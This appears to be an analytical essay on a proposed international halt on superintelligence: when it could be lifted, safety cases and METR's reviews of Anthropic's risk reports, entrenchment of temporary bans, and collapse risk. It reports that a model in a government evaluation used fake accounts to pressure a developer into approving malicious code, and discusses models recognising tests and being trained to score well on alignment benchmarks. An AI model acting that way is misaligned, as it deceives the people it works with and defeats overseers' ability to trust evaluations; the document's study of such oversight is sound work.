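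Officials could also get a favourable result by wording the question carefully, or companies could win people over with advertisements about cures for cancer, without making ASI any safer. People might also remain afraid of ASI long after scientists had stopped worrying, as Barnett might say of nuclear power. It's less clear that this would be a mistake. The public would share the risk, and people can reasonably refuse even a small chance of extinction, or not want the world that ASI would create. A scientific consensus is meant to establish that ASI is safe, while public support concerns who has the right to take the remaining risk. Governments that adopt both conditions should expect that sometimes only one will be met.

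### An accepted safety case

A safety case gives the judges something more definite to examine, because it breaks the argument into claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example for current models. It argues that the risk from misalignment is low by supporting eight main claims, including that Anthropic has considered the threats that matter and that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Two others are that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

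Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. A critic can reject any of these and see how much of the conclusion still holds. A critic can't do this with a survey of experts, because two experts may give the same answer for incompatible reasons.

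Much of Anthropic's argument would be useless for an ASI, however. Nobody could argue that it lacked dangerous abilities. Safeguards built for current models might not contain it, and all earlier experience would be with weaker models. The case would have to rest almost entirely on how developers had trained the system and what they could find out about its goals.

Larsen would require less before developers build more capable models. He thinks a safety case based on control is enough, and that people could plausibly control even moderately superhuman AIs, especially ones that are superhuman only in certain fields. So two governments might both require a safety case but mean very different things by it.

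An agency could wrongly accept a safety case if the developers had overlooked a threat, or if they chose which evidence the reviewers saw. It could also reject a good safety case, since no argument about a complicated system is complete. Governments could make it harder to reject a good case by requiring reviewers to name the claim they reject and describe the evidence that would change their minds.

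### METR's review of Anthropic's report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

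If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, every improvement weakens the argument for its safety, and the argument doesn't apply to ASI. This makes it harder to end a halt with a safety case. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Studying the models directly might have made the reviewers more or less confident.

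Anthropic had also raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). More capable models would raise the risk even if alignment methods hadn't got worse, but the change shows that the methods weren't improving fast enough to compensate.

Even when a model behaves well, experts may disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognise tests more often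 than it believes. Until researchers can separate these explanations, passing such tests is weak evidence that a model is aligned.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies reporting good results on alignment benchmarks may have trained their models to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are discussing how outsiders could audit safety claims before anyone has made claims precise enough to audit.

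### Who could certify the result

Outside evaluators like METR are the obvious candidates, and they have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating AI research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, after getting far more access, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this risk was low for Anthropic's July models, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

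Outsiders couldn't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might have helped other companies build AI faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were quite uncertain.

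A halt would weaken the commercial reasons for secrecy but make disclosure more dangerous. Readers could probably learn a lot about how to build ASI from evidence that a particular design is safe. Thousands of researchers would need to see this evidence to reach a broad scientific consensus, but as few people as possible should see it to keep the design from spreading. If governments chose a small panel to review the evidence, everyone else would have to trust its members, and the United States and China would each want some of their own scientists on it.

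One way to reduce this problem is to publish the general theory of why a method works and keep the engineering details secret. The wider field could then look for mistakes in the theory, while the panel checked that the project had applied it properly. It is doubtful that anyone could cleanly separate the theory from the engineering details, since a good theory of how to control an AI's goals might also be a good theory of how to make it more capable.

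### The circularity problem

Whoever judges whether alignment science is mature will lack the most relevant evidence, which is how its methods perform on a superintelligence. Researchers can test the methods on weaker systems, but methods that work there may fail on a system much more intelligent than its makers. A test on a superintelligence would settle the question, but the halt exists to prevent anyone from building one, and a failed test might kill everyone.

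Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects the change to come when models become better than the people supervising them. Everything researchers have learned so far comes from before that point, when supervisors can usually spot bad work and fix it. After it, earlier models will provide more and more of the feedback that shapes each new generation.

Irving gives a small example of how good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, he worked at DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which the team had trained mostly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. The team could fix the problem because they noticed it and it did little harm.

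Not everyone expects such failures to continue. Irving says that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better. The two have disagreed for about eight years, which suggests that more evidence of the same kind won't settle their disagreement.

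Engineers sometimes get a dangerous thing right without a full-scale test. Before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, some of the scientists involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Browne recounts that they calculated this was extraordinarily unlikely, went ahead, and were right. They could calculate this because physicists already had a good quantitative theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how training gives an AI its goals.

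Alignment researchers might develop a theory of alignment during a halt. Irving's new nonprofit, Resolution, works on this kind of theory, although it doesn't expect to produce a complete proof of safety. It hopes to show, for example, that one family of training methods avoids a particular obstacle and another doesn't. A result like this could save researchers from spending years on a bad method. But a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, and researchers would still have to show that a real system with billions of parameters satisfied them. Proving that a method works under certain assumptions therefore wouldn't be enough to end the halt, though proving that it fails could justify extending it.

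Staged tests would supply some of the missing evidence. Governments could let researchers train a slightly more capable model, check whether the alignment methods still worked, and then decide on the next step. They'd learn more if the researchers had to predict each result, because a series of correct predictions is hard to achieve by luck. But Anthropic warns in its report that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Ten successful steps would therefore be weak evidence that the methods would still work after an eleventh that made the model more capable than its supervisors. Researchers can try to imitate that situation on a small scale, for instance by having people who know no chemistry supervise a model that does. This needs no new frontier model, so it could probably continue under a halt. However, unlike the supervisors of a superintelligence, these people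 could consult a human expert.

If researchers could read an AI's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to rely on its behaviour. At present they can sometimes identify and switch on features inside a model that go with certain inputs or outputs, but according to Scher and colleagues, the rest is effectively opaque. Even a much better tool would have been developed on weaker models, and an ASI might represent its plans in ways the tool couldn't detect. So this approach has the same circularity, although it might reveal a change before the model acted on it.

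The three approaches would be more convincing together. If researchers used a theory to predict what they would find inside the next model, and the predictions were right at several successive stages, they would have a reason to trust the theory at the stage they couldn't test. That's roughly how engineers come to trust a design for a larger bridge. Some risk would remain, so a government that demanded certainty would never lift the halt.

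### Whether the halt would slow the science

MIRI wants to give alignment researchers as much time as they need. Without a race, they could check one another's results and abandon methods that only seemed to work. Developers could also use safer but less efficient training methods. Irving thinks that even a temporary pause might let them use algorithms that run two to ten times slower, which no company would accept while its competitors were close behind.

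MIRI's proposal would restrict research partly to keep training methods from becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different ways of building AI, which would probably need much less computing power than current ones. A treaty based on counting chips couldn't do much about those approaches.

This restriction could hurt alignment more than MIRI admits. Some researchers want to replace today's opaque networks with AI that people can understand, which means looking for a different way to build AI. MIRI's draft might require the officials who enforce its research rules to forbid this work, even though it is one of the more promising routes to a solution. One of the drafters conceded in an online discussion that the team had no good answers yet about exactly what the article on restricted research should cover. Those details will largely determine how much alignment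 research can continue.

Larsen agrees that extra years would help, perhaps a great deal, but he objects to spending them on weak models when researchers could be studying more capable ones under control. He thinks people should give up studying the more capable models only if they accept a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed. Another critic complained that the draft blurs the difference between needing to halt for decades and possibly needing to. If alignment could be solved in ten years with good models and plenty of computing power, a halt that withholds both might make it take thirty.

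Some of this disagreement depends on when the halt begins. One participant in the discussion expected that by the time governments agreed on a deal, companies would already have reached the limit of what was safe to build. The regime would then have no reason to pursue more capable models soon, and the two plans would begin in much the same way. Larsen's argument is strongest if the models that exist when the halt starts are much less capable than the most capable ones people could control.

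METR's review suggests that this gap is small or that nobody can yet measure it. If METR is right that the present risk is low mainly because models are limited, Anthropic hasn't shown that it has even its existing models under control. Given the evidence from 2026, Larsen's own condition would require researchers to stop and improve monitoring before training anything stronger. It would also require a way to resume afterward, which the draft Agreement leaves to the Executive Council.

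### What existing models could contribute

If people could keep using today's models, alignment researchers would start the halt with many capable assistants. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's claim that Claude, Anthropic's model, now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

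These figures describe research that makes AI more capable, and researchers can't assume that alignment would speed up as much. A task is well specified when people can easily tell whether a model has succeeded at it. If a new training method makes models better at programming, a test will show it within days, but much of alignment lacks such a test. If models doubled the speed of half the alignment work and did nothing for the rest, twenty years of research would take fifteen years, instead of the ten it would take if all the work went twice as fast.

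AI models may help most with theory. They can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs, and a wrong proof does no harm if someone catches it. Irving therefore thinks theoretical alignment work may be unusually easy to automate, and Resolution plans to rely on it heavily. Models would be less useful for deciding whether a theorem captures what people care about, which is where a flaw could most easily go unnoticed.

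Researchers would also have to be careful about what they asked these models to certify. Anthropic's report included Claude's review of the risk assessment. This is a sensible way to find errors, because people can check any mistake Claude points out. But if Claude finds nothing wrong, that's weak evidence that Claude is safe.

### The odds of meeting several conditions

Governments that worry about missing something may want to add conditions. Suppose they adopt MIRI's four and add strong public support from the Statement. Suppose also that each condition has an 80% chance of coming true within 20 years, and that the five are independent, so that success with one makes success with another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five come true is:

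0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The halt would probably still be in force after 20 years, even though each of the five conditions looked likely to be met. For an 80% chance of meeting all five, each would need a chance of about 96%.

The conditions are almost certainly not independent. Good relations between the United States and China would help with a global project, controls on misuse and shared research, and bad relations would hurt all three. For example, there might be a 75% chance of good relations, which would give each condition a 95% chance of being met, and a 25% chance of bad relations, which would give each only a 35% chance. Each condition would still have an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five would rise to about 58%. That chance can't exceed the 80% chance of meeting any single condition.

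Some conditions may also conflict. Strict controls on the spread of AI, together with a single global project, would put a lot of power in a few hands, which might make it harder to satisfy a condition about the concentration of power. The true figure could then be lower than 33%.

Social conditions would make the halt especially hard to end. If governments also required progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability, and each condition had the same independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 17%. Even this is too optimistic, because the conditions have to hold at the same time, and governments might meet each one at some point during the 20 years without ever meeting all eight at once. Once researchers have solved alignment, they're unlikely to forget the solution, but unemployment can rise again and a stable peace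 can end.

None of this is a reason to drop a condition that the world needs. If ASI would be catastrophic without reliable alignment methods, the world must wait for those methods, however unlikely they are. For each social condition, governments should ask whether ending the halt without it would cause irreparable harm. The harm from unemployment could probably be repaired, since a rich society could still decide later to support people without jobs. Concentration of power would probably be irreparable, because whoever controlled an aligned ASI might never have to give up that control.

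## Whether temporary bans and their institutions outlive their purpose

Even if researchers solve alignment and governments meet their other conditions for ending the halt, somebody still has to lift it. By then it might have thousands of inspectors, a settled budget, and a generation of officials who have never worked without it. Entrenchment is the tendency of a rule or body to persist after the reason for it has gone. Political scientists have studied it for about fifty years, mostly by measuring how long government bodies last. They have found that many bodies come to an end, but a rule can outlast the body that enforces it.

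### How a ban can outlast its reason

People whose jobs depend on a rule have a reason to keep it. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reviews theories that when an international body finishes its task, its staff will look for new ones to justify its existence. The European Commission of the Danube is a possible example. Governments created it by treaty in 1856 and expected it to finish its work on the river within two years, but it acquired its own ships, police and courts and lasted until 1939. Its member governments also found it useful for trade, so the interests of its staff don't fully explain its survival. Under MIRI's draft Agreement, the staff of the Coalition Technical Body couldn't prolong the halt themselves, but they would write the reports the Executive Council relied on. They would have less reason to resist ending the halt if governments planned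 to keep the chip registers and inspections afterwards.

Firms and workers adapt to a rule too. During a halt, a company that owned one of the best existing models wouldn't have to fear a much better one. Makers of monitoring equipment would have a guaranteed market, and people whose jobs AI had threatened would feel safer. AI developers and chipmakers would lobby to end the halt, and at first they would probably be much stronger than the groups that benefited from it. But their investors wouldn't wait forever, and after twenty years many of the companies that had wanted to build ASI might have closed or moved into another business, while those that profited from the halt would still be there.

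Officials also get more blame for disasters than for benefits that never arrive. In 1962, President Kennedy gave an award to Frances Kelsey for refusing to approve thalidomide in the United States, after the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Kelsey deserved the award, but officials who delay a useful drug are seldom blamed as much as those who approve a harmful one, because nobody can name the patients the useful drug would have saved. An official who kept the halt too long would be in the same position. With ASI, though, this bias is hard to distinguish from good judgement, because lifting the halt too early might kill everyone.

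Even an official with no such bias might wait a long time before lifting a halt. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) models a politician deciding whether to close an agency. The politician learns about the agency only from occasional scandals and accidents, and can't easily undo a closure. The politician therefore waits until the expected benefit of closing the agency exceeds both the drawbacks of closing it and the value of learning more. The decision to lift a halt on AI has the same features in an extreme form. A halt that worked would produce few events to learn from, and most of them, such as the discovery of a secret laboratory, would look like reasons to continue.

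Lost expertise can make a restart harder. American companies built two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia after decades with very little nuclear construction. They finished about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost, partly because suppliers and workers were out of practice. After a long halt on AI, few engineers would remember how a frontier training run can go wrong, and governments would need those engineers to judge whether a new run was safe. Lost expertise would probably be a smaller problem for AI than it was for reactors, since the old models, code and papers would still exist.

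Stigma would help enforce the halt, because researchers who would be ashamed to work on ASI don't need inspectors to stop them. But people can absorb a rule so thoroughly that they stop asking what it is for, and their disgust at ASI wouldn't disappear as soon as somebody solved alignment.

A voting rule can also preserve a ban that most members no longer want, as the vetoes in MIRI's draft might. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to close under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least part of Congress. The Executive Council would always be divided, because rival states would sit on it.

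### How long government bodies last

The belief that agencies are almost immortal comes in large part from Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that Kaufman found only 15% of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, or about 0.3% a year. Kaufman admitted that his sample heavily favoured survivors. He compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 appeared in neither group.

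Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following agencies from their creation. He found 426 that the federal government had created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by the end of the period. That is 59%, as the Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article gives 62%. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so about 4% closed in a typical year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. Many closed after a change of government. For example, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and a new Republican majority closed it in 1995.

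Lewis's figures are less encouraging for anyone who wants to end a rule, because he counted an agency as closed if it lost its separate identity, even when its staff and some of its functions moved elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, it gave the commission's remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority. Governments could likewise replace the Coalition Technical Body with another agency and leave the ban on training unchanged.

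The timing of agency closures is also awkward for MIRI. Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first, peaks about five years after its creation, and then falls. Earlier scholars had thought the risk was highest just after creation and fell steadily as the agency gained allies. MIRI expects alignment to take much longer than five years, so if a treaty body followed the same pattern, a solution would probably arrive after the period when governments were most willing to close the body.

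Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936, during the Depression. More than half lasted twelve years or less, and only 16 still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of those that ended, so the party that founded a body may also close it.

| New Deal bodies | Number | Average lifespan to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
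| Relief bodies | 8 | 8 years |
| All others | 55 | 31 years |
| Created by law | 25 | 37 years |
| Not created by law | 38 | 23 years |
| With an expiry clause | 11 | 22 years |
| Without one | 52 | 30 years |

The relief bodies are the best evidence that an institution created for an emergency can end with it, but everyone could see when the Depression was over. A treaty body that policed AI would be more like the bodies created by law, which lasted much longer. Even the bodies with an expiry clause lasted 22 years on average, which is long for something meant to be temporary. These are simple averages from small groups, and they don't show that any one feature caused a body to last.

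International organisations often cease to exist too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 (39%) no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure excludes the survivors, which include 11 of the 24 organisations founded before 1900.

How these organisations ended matters more for the halt than how many did. Successors replaced 61 of them, 40 merged with or were absorbed into other organisations, 48 ended through inactivity, and four ended because their treaties expired. Governments formally dissolved the other 58 whose fate is known. A full lifting of the halt would resemble these dissolutions if governments didn't keep the monitoring, because it would be a deliberate closure with no successor. That happened to about one in ten of all the organisations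 in the data.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that security organisations die more often than average, usually during wars and other upheavals, and tend not to be replaced. Technical and scientific organisations die less often, as do those with worldwide membership or a broad range of functions. A body that policed AI would have a security purpose, technical work, a narrow mandate and, if MIRI got its way, nearly worldwide membership. Its purpose and mandate are associated with a higher risk of dying, and its technical work and membership with a lower one. The finding about security organisations is more relevant to whether such a body would collapse than to whether it would become entrenched.

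An organisation can also survive without achieving anything. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. Gray called an organisation a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with one another than she estimated they would, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a common language.

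The 38% includes organisations that failed at a purpose that still exists, such as a free-trade organisation that never increased trade, so it doesn't measure how many have outlived their purpose. The closest equivalent under a halt would be a treaty body that kept holding meetings while secret projects trained forbidden models. Gray's work is more useful for understanding how organisations change. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade after its founding in 1975, but from 1990 it became an effective peacekeeping organisation. In a recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray lists change as a separate condition, alongside life, stagnation, and decline or death. A body created to stop ASI might similarly move on to policing narrow AI, which would give it a reason to exist even if the halt were no longer needed.

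### How four temporary bans turned out

Since rules can outlive agencies, it helps to look directly at bans that began as temporary.

| Ban | Stated end | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | When scientists had better evaluated the hazards or could contain them | Scientists | Most work resumed in 1975 |
| US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | The US government | Funding resumed in December 2017 |
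| Commercial whaling moratorium, voted in 1982 | No end date, but a review by 1990 | International Whaling Commission | Still in force |
| Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, 2005 | After five years | Voters, then Parliament | Five extensions, the latest to the end of 2030 |

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. One such experiment was inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might then infect people. Seven months later, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, but they continued to defer the most hazardous experiments.

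The pause ended quickly, partly because the people judging the danger were eager to get back to work. They could also limit the danger by using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't live outside them, so they didn't have to prove that the experiments were harmless. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated. Its advisory committee on the subject lasted far longer than the pause. The committee took up the review of gene therapy, and NIH gave it a new name and a broader role in 2019.

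After several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more dangerous. It promised a study of the risks and benefits, followed by a new policy. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments, and NIH lifted the pause the same month. Officials could meet the condition for ending the pause on their own because they needed only a way to make decisions. They didn't need agreement that the research was safe, and many scientists still thought it wasn't. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

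The whaling moratorium should worry supporters of a halt most. The International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effect on whale populations by 1990 and to consider limits other than zero. Its scientists did much of this work and devised a cautious method for calculating safe catch limits. In 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee resigned because the Commission wouldn't act on the committee's unanimous advice. The Commission accepted the method the next year but decided not to use it until members agreed on an inspection system, which they never did.

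The promise was weak because the members had only bound themselves to consider a change. Three-quarters of those voting have to agree to new catch limits, and many governments had come to oppose commercial whaling on principle, however many whales there were. Some countries resumed commercial whaling despite the ban. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, as the rules allowed, resumed in 1993, and Iceland did in 2006. In 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to permit some commercial catches, and Japan left the following year.

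Switzerland's case is different because the ban would have ended if politicians had done nothing. It lasted because majorities repeatedly voted for it, without anyone needing a veto. In November 2005, about 56% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. A government-funded research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular danger to health or the environment, but also that Swiss farmers would gain little from the crops then available. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. Farmers liked being able to sell their food as free of genetic modification, shoppers showed little interest in modified food, and politicians hadn't settled how to keep modified and unmodified crops apart.

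Not all of these bans fit Barnett's division between moratoriums that soon end and those that become indefinite. The recombinant DNA pause clearly belongs in the first group. He puts the gain-of-function pause there too, but it lasted three years and a similar one followed in 2025. The whaling moratorium more or less fits the second group, though the countries that most wanted to hunt whales have escaped it. The Swiss moratorium fits neither group, because it has always had an end date and will have lasted 25 years if it runs to the end of 2030.

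The kind of condition set for lifting a ban seems to matter. In both American cases, the people in charge had to agree on precautions or a procedure, which they could do while still disagreeing about the danger. The Whaling Commission promised a review and the Swiss voters chose a date, but neither said what finding would settle whether to continue. MIRI's first two conditions do specify a finding, that methods for aligning ASI work, but it is much harder to establish than anything the scientists at Asilomar had to show.

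Four cases can't establish this pattern or show how often temporary bans become permanent. They are also well known, and a ban that has lasted forty years is easier to remember than one that ended after six months. Anyone relying on famous examples is likely to repeat Kaufman's mistake of sampling survivors. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to list all the bans that governments described as temporary when they adopted them, and follow each from the start, as Lewis did with agencies. Even then, few of them would resemble a worldwide prohibition on a technology with enormous military value. The four cases do show that a promised review can lead to nothing, that an expiry date can be replaced by a later one, and that a pause can also end within a year.

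### When a lasting ban counts as entrenched

A ban's age is a poor guide to whether it has outlived its purpose. The whaling moratorium covers both Antarctic blue whales, which are still far rarer than they were before industrial whaling, and minke whales, which number in the hundreds of thousands. If its purpose is to protect whale populations, the reason for it still holds for blue whales but is mostly gone for minkes, even though the moratorium is equally old for both.

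One useful test of a ban is whether the people in charge would adopt it today if it didn't exist. The Swiss moratorium probably passes, since Parliament in effect adopts it again every few years. The whaling moratorium may not. In 1982 the Commission adopted it by 25 votes to 7, just over the three-quarters it needed. In 2018 members voted 40 to 27, or about 60%, for a declaration in favour of keeping it. On those numbers, the Commission could neither have adopted the moratorium in 2018 nor lifted it. A halt on AI could be in the same position if one superpower changed its mind, because the two governments would no longer agree on starting the halt or on ending it.

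MIRI could fairly say that if alignment were still unsolved after sixty years, a halt still in force would not be entrenched, because it would still be serving its purpose. But somebody has to notice when that purpose has been met. Scientists can count whales, and economists in the 1930s could count the unemployed, but nobody has a comparable measure of how well people understand alignment. Officials could go on believing in good faith that ASI was too dangerous long after it had become safe, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell such a halt from a justified one.

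People might also replace their original reason for a ban with a new one. Many governments that first supported the whaling moratorium to save declining whale populations now think killing whales for profit is wrong. After decades without ASI, people might oppose it because they liked having work that mattered, or because they didn't want to share the world with something more intelligent than themselves. This would be their own choice rather than entrenchment if they had considered a safe ASI and rejected it. The critics' complaint would be justified if people couldn't imagine any other arrangement, or if a few governments kept the ban in place against everyone else's wishes.

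### What would push governments to lift a halt on AI

The bans on whaling and modified crops cost little to keep. By 1982 whaling was already a small and shrinking business in most countries, and Swiss farmers would have earned little from modified crops. Recombinant DNA was much more valuable. It soon became the basis of a new industry, and scientists could already see in 1974 what they were missing. ASI might be worth more than all other technologies together. If Barnett is even partly right about how rich it could make a country, keeping a halt after the reason for it has gone would be very expensive. The value of lifting a ban doesn't explain every case, however. The gain-of-function pause also ended, and there was little money to be made from lifting it.

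Norway, Iceland and Japan defied most of the world, and risked boycotts and sanctions, to keep whaling, which contributed almost nothing to their economies. It is therefore hard to believe that every country would forgo ASI for centuries after it had become safe. MIRI's draft has much stronger enforcement than the Whaling Commission, which lets members exempt themselves by objecting. But that enforcement would depend on governments that stood to gain from ending the halt.

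This pressure could be weaker than the potential benefits of ASI suggest. People don't usually miss a product they have never had, and under MIRI's draft they could keep using existing AI. The companies that wanted to build ASI might also have lost much of their influence by the time there was a good case for lifting the halt. But people who have used capable AI have a better idea of what they are giving up than Swiss shoppers had with genetically modified maize.

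Governments can share the commercial gains from superintelligence. If the United States and China both expected to become much richer, and trusted each other to divide the benefits, both would have a reason to vote for an exit. But they can't both gain a military advantage over each other, so its military value is more likely to make one side break the halt than to make both agree to end it. A joint project, which MIRI lists among its conditions, would help only if neither government thought the other could take it over.

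## Whether the halt would collapse before anyone lifts it

The halt would end without anyone lifting it if one government broke it to get ahead of the other. Eli Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% risk that within five years a deal would either dissolve or survive on paper but lose most of its force. He thinks each outcome accounts for about half of the risk, and says the estimate is very uncertain.

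In his 2025 discussion with Raymond Arnold, Thomas Larsen said his main concern was how much could go wrong over thirty years, including countries suddenly pulling out. His group had run several war games of this kind of regime, and it often broke down. He strongly favours measures that would make it harder to leave. War games are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it would, because the players get through years of diplomacy in a few hours and don't face the consequences.

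*Introducing Plan A* treats arms control as the clearest precedent. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The last treaty expired in 2026, and would have done so even if Russia had stayed, because it allowed only one extension. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed for a different reason. It barely lasted two years before the United States left because a new president disliked it, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.

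Better inspections would not have saved the Iran deal. Friedman argues more generally, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. MIRI's draft has the same weakness, since most of its detail is about catching violations.

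### An 8% to 10% risk each year

If Lifland is right, between 60% and 65% of such deals would still be intact after five years. If the risk is the same every year, it comes to 8% to 10% a year, because 0.65^(1/5) ≈ 0.92 and 0.60^(1/5) ≈ 0.90. The chance that a deal is still intact after t years is then:

between 0.60^(t/5) and 0.65^(t/5)

At that rate, half of all deals would fail within seven or eight years. Plan A needs about ten years to reach ASI, so it would probably fail before then. A halt that waited 45 years for augmented researchers to solve alignment would almost certainly fail first.

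But the risk may not stay constant. According to Friedman, the analysis behind Plan A gives about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, while a constant rate would give 58% to 64%. If both estimates are right, the yearly risk falls to about 3% or 4% after the fifth year. The table's last column assumes it then stays at that level.

| Years since the deal began | Still intact, constant risk | Still intact, lower risk after year 5 |
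|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 52% |
| 30 | 5–8% | 21–29% |
| 45 | 1–2% | 11–19% |

The last column is a rough inference from two estimates that may not come from the same person. But it shows how much depends on what happens after the early years, and there is little evidence about that. A 45-year halt has almost no chance of lasting if the risk stays constant, but roughly a one-in-six chance with the lower risk.

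The risk of collapse may fall over time. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies are most likely to close about five years after their creation, and a treaty body might follow the same pattern. Several arms treaties also lasted much longer than a constant risk of 8% to 10% would suggest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each lasted about thirty years. But these treaties are famous, and people tend to forget the ones that failed early. Technology might also help. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that the scenario's authors expect agreements to become more stable once lie detection works well, because anyone planning to cheat would need an excuse for refusing a test.

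The risk could also rise, because cheaper chips and better methods would let a secret project succeed with less equipment. A halt might therefore become more secure politically but easier to evade.

A deal can also be impaired without dissolving. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme for well over a decade, but the convention is still in force today. A halt violated in this way might still be worth having, since a secret project with a small share of the world's chips would probably take years longer to reach ASI than an open race would. Governments could also repair the halt if they found the violation in time. Until they did, though, they might keep waiting for a mature science of alignment, believing they were safe.

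### Restarting after a collapse

Suppose the halt begins in 2027 and one of the two governments abandons it in 2039. A government that meant to race would probably ignore the draft Agreement's requirements to give notice and surrender chips. It would have the data centres that had been running permitted models, the code and papers from before the halt, and whatever alignment researchers had since learned about how models work. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the Strict Threshold, in less than twelve days. If governments had planned to end the halt with germline engineering, and the first augmented children had been born in 2037, those children would be two years old.

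The other government would have to respond quickly. It could attack the data centres, which the draft allows as a last resort, or it could start training too. Neither government would have time to check whether twelve years of safety research on weaker models applied to the new ones. A shortage of experienced engineers might slow both at first, but it would also make mistakes more likely.

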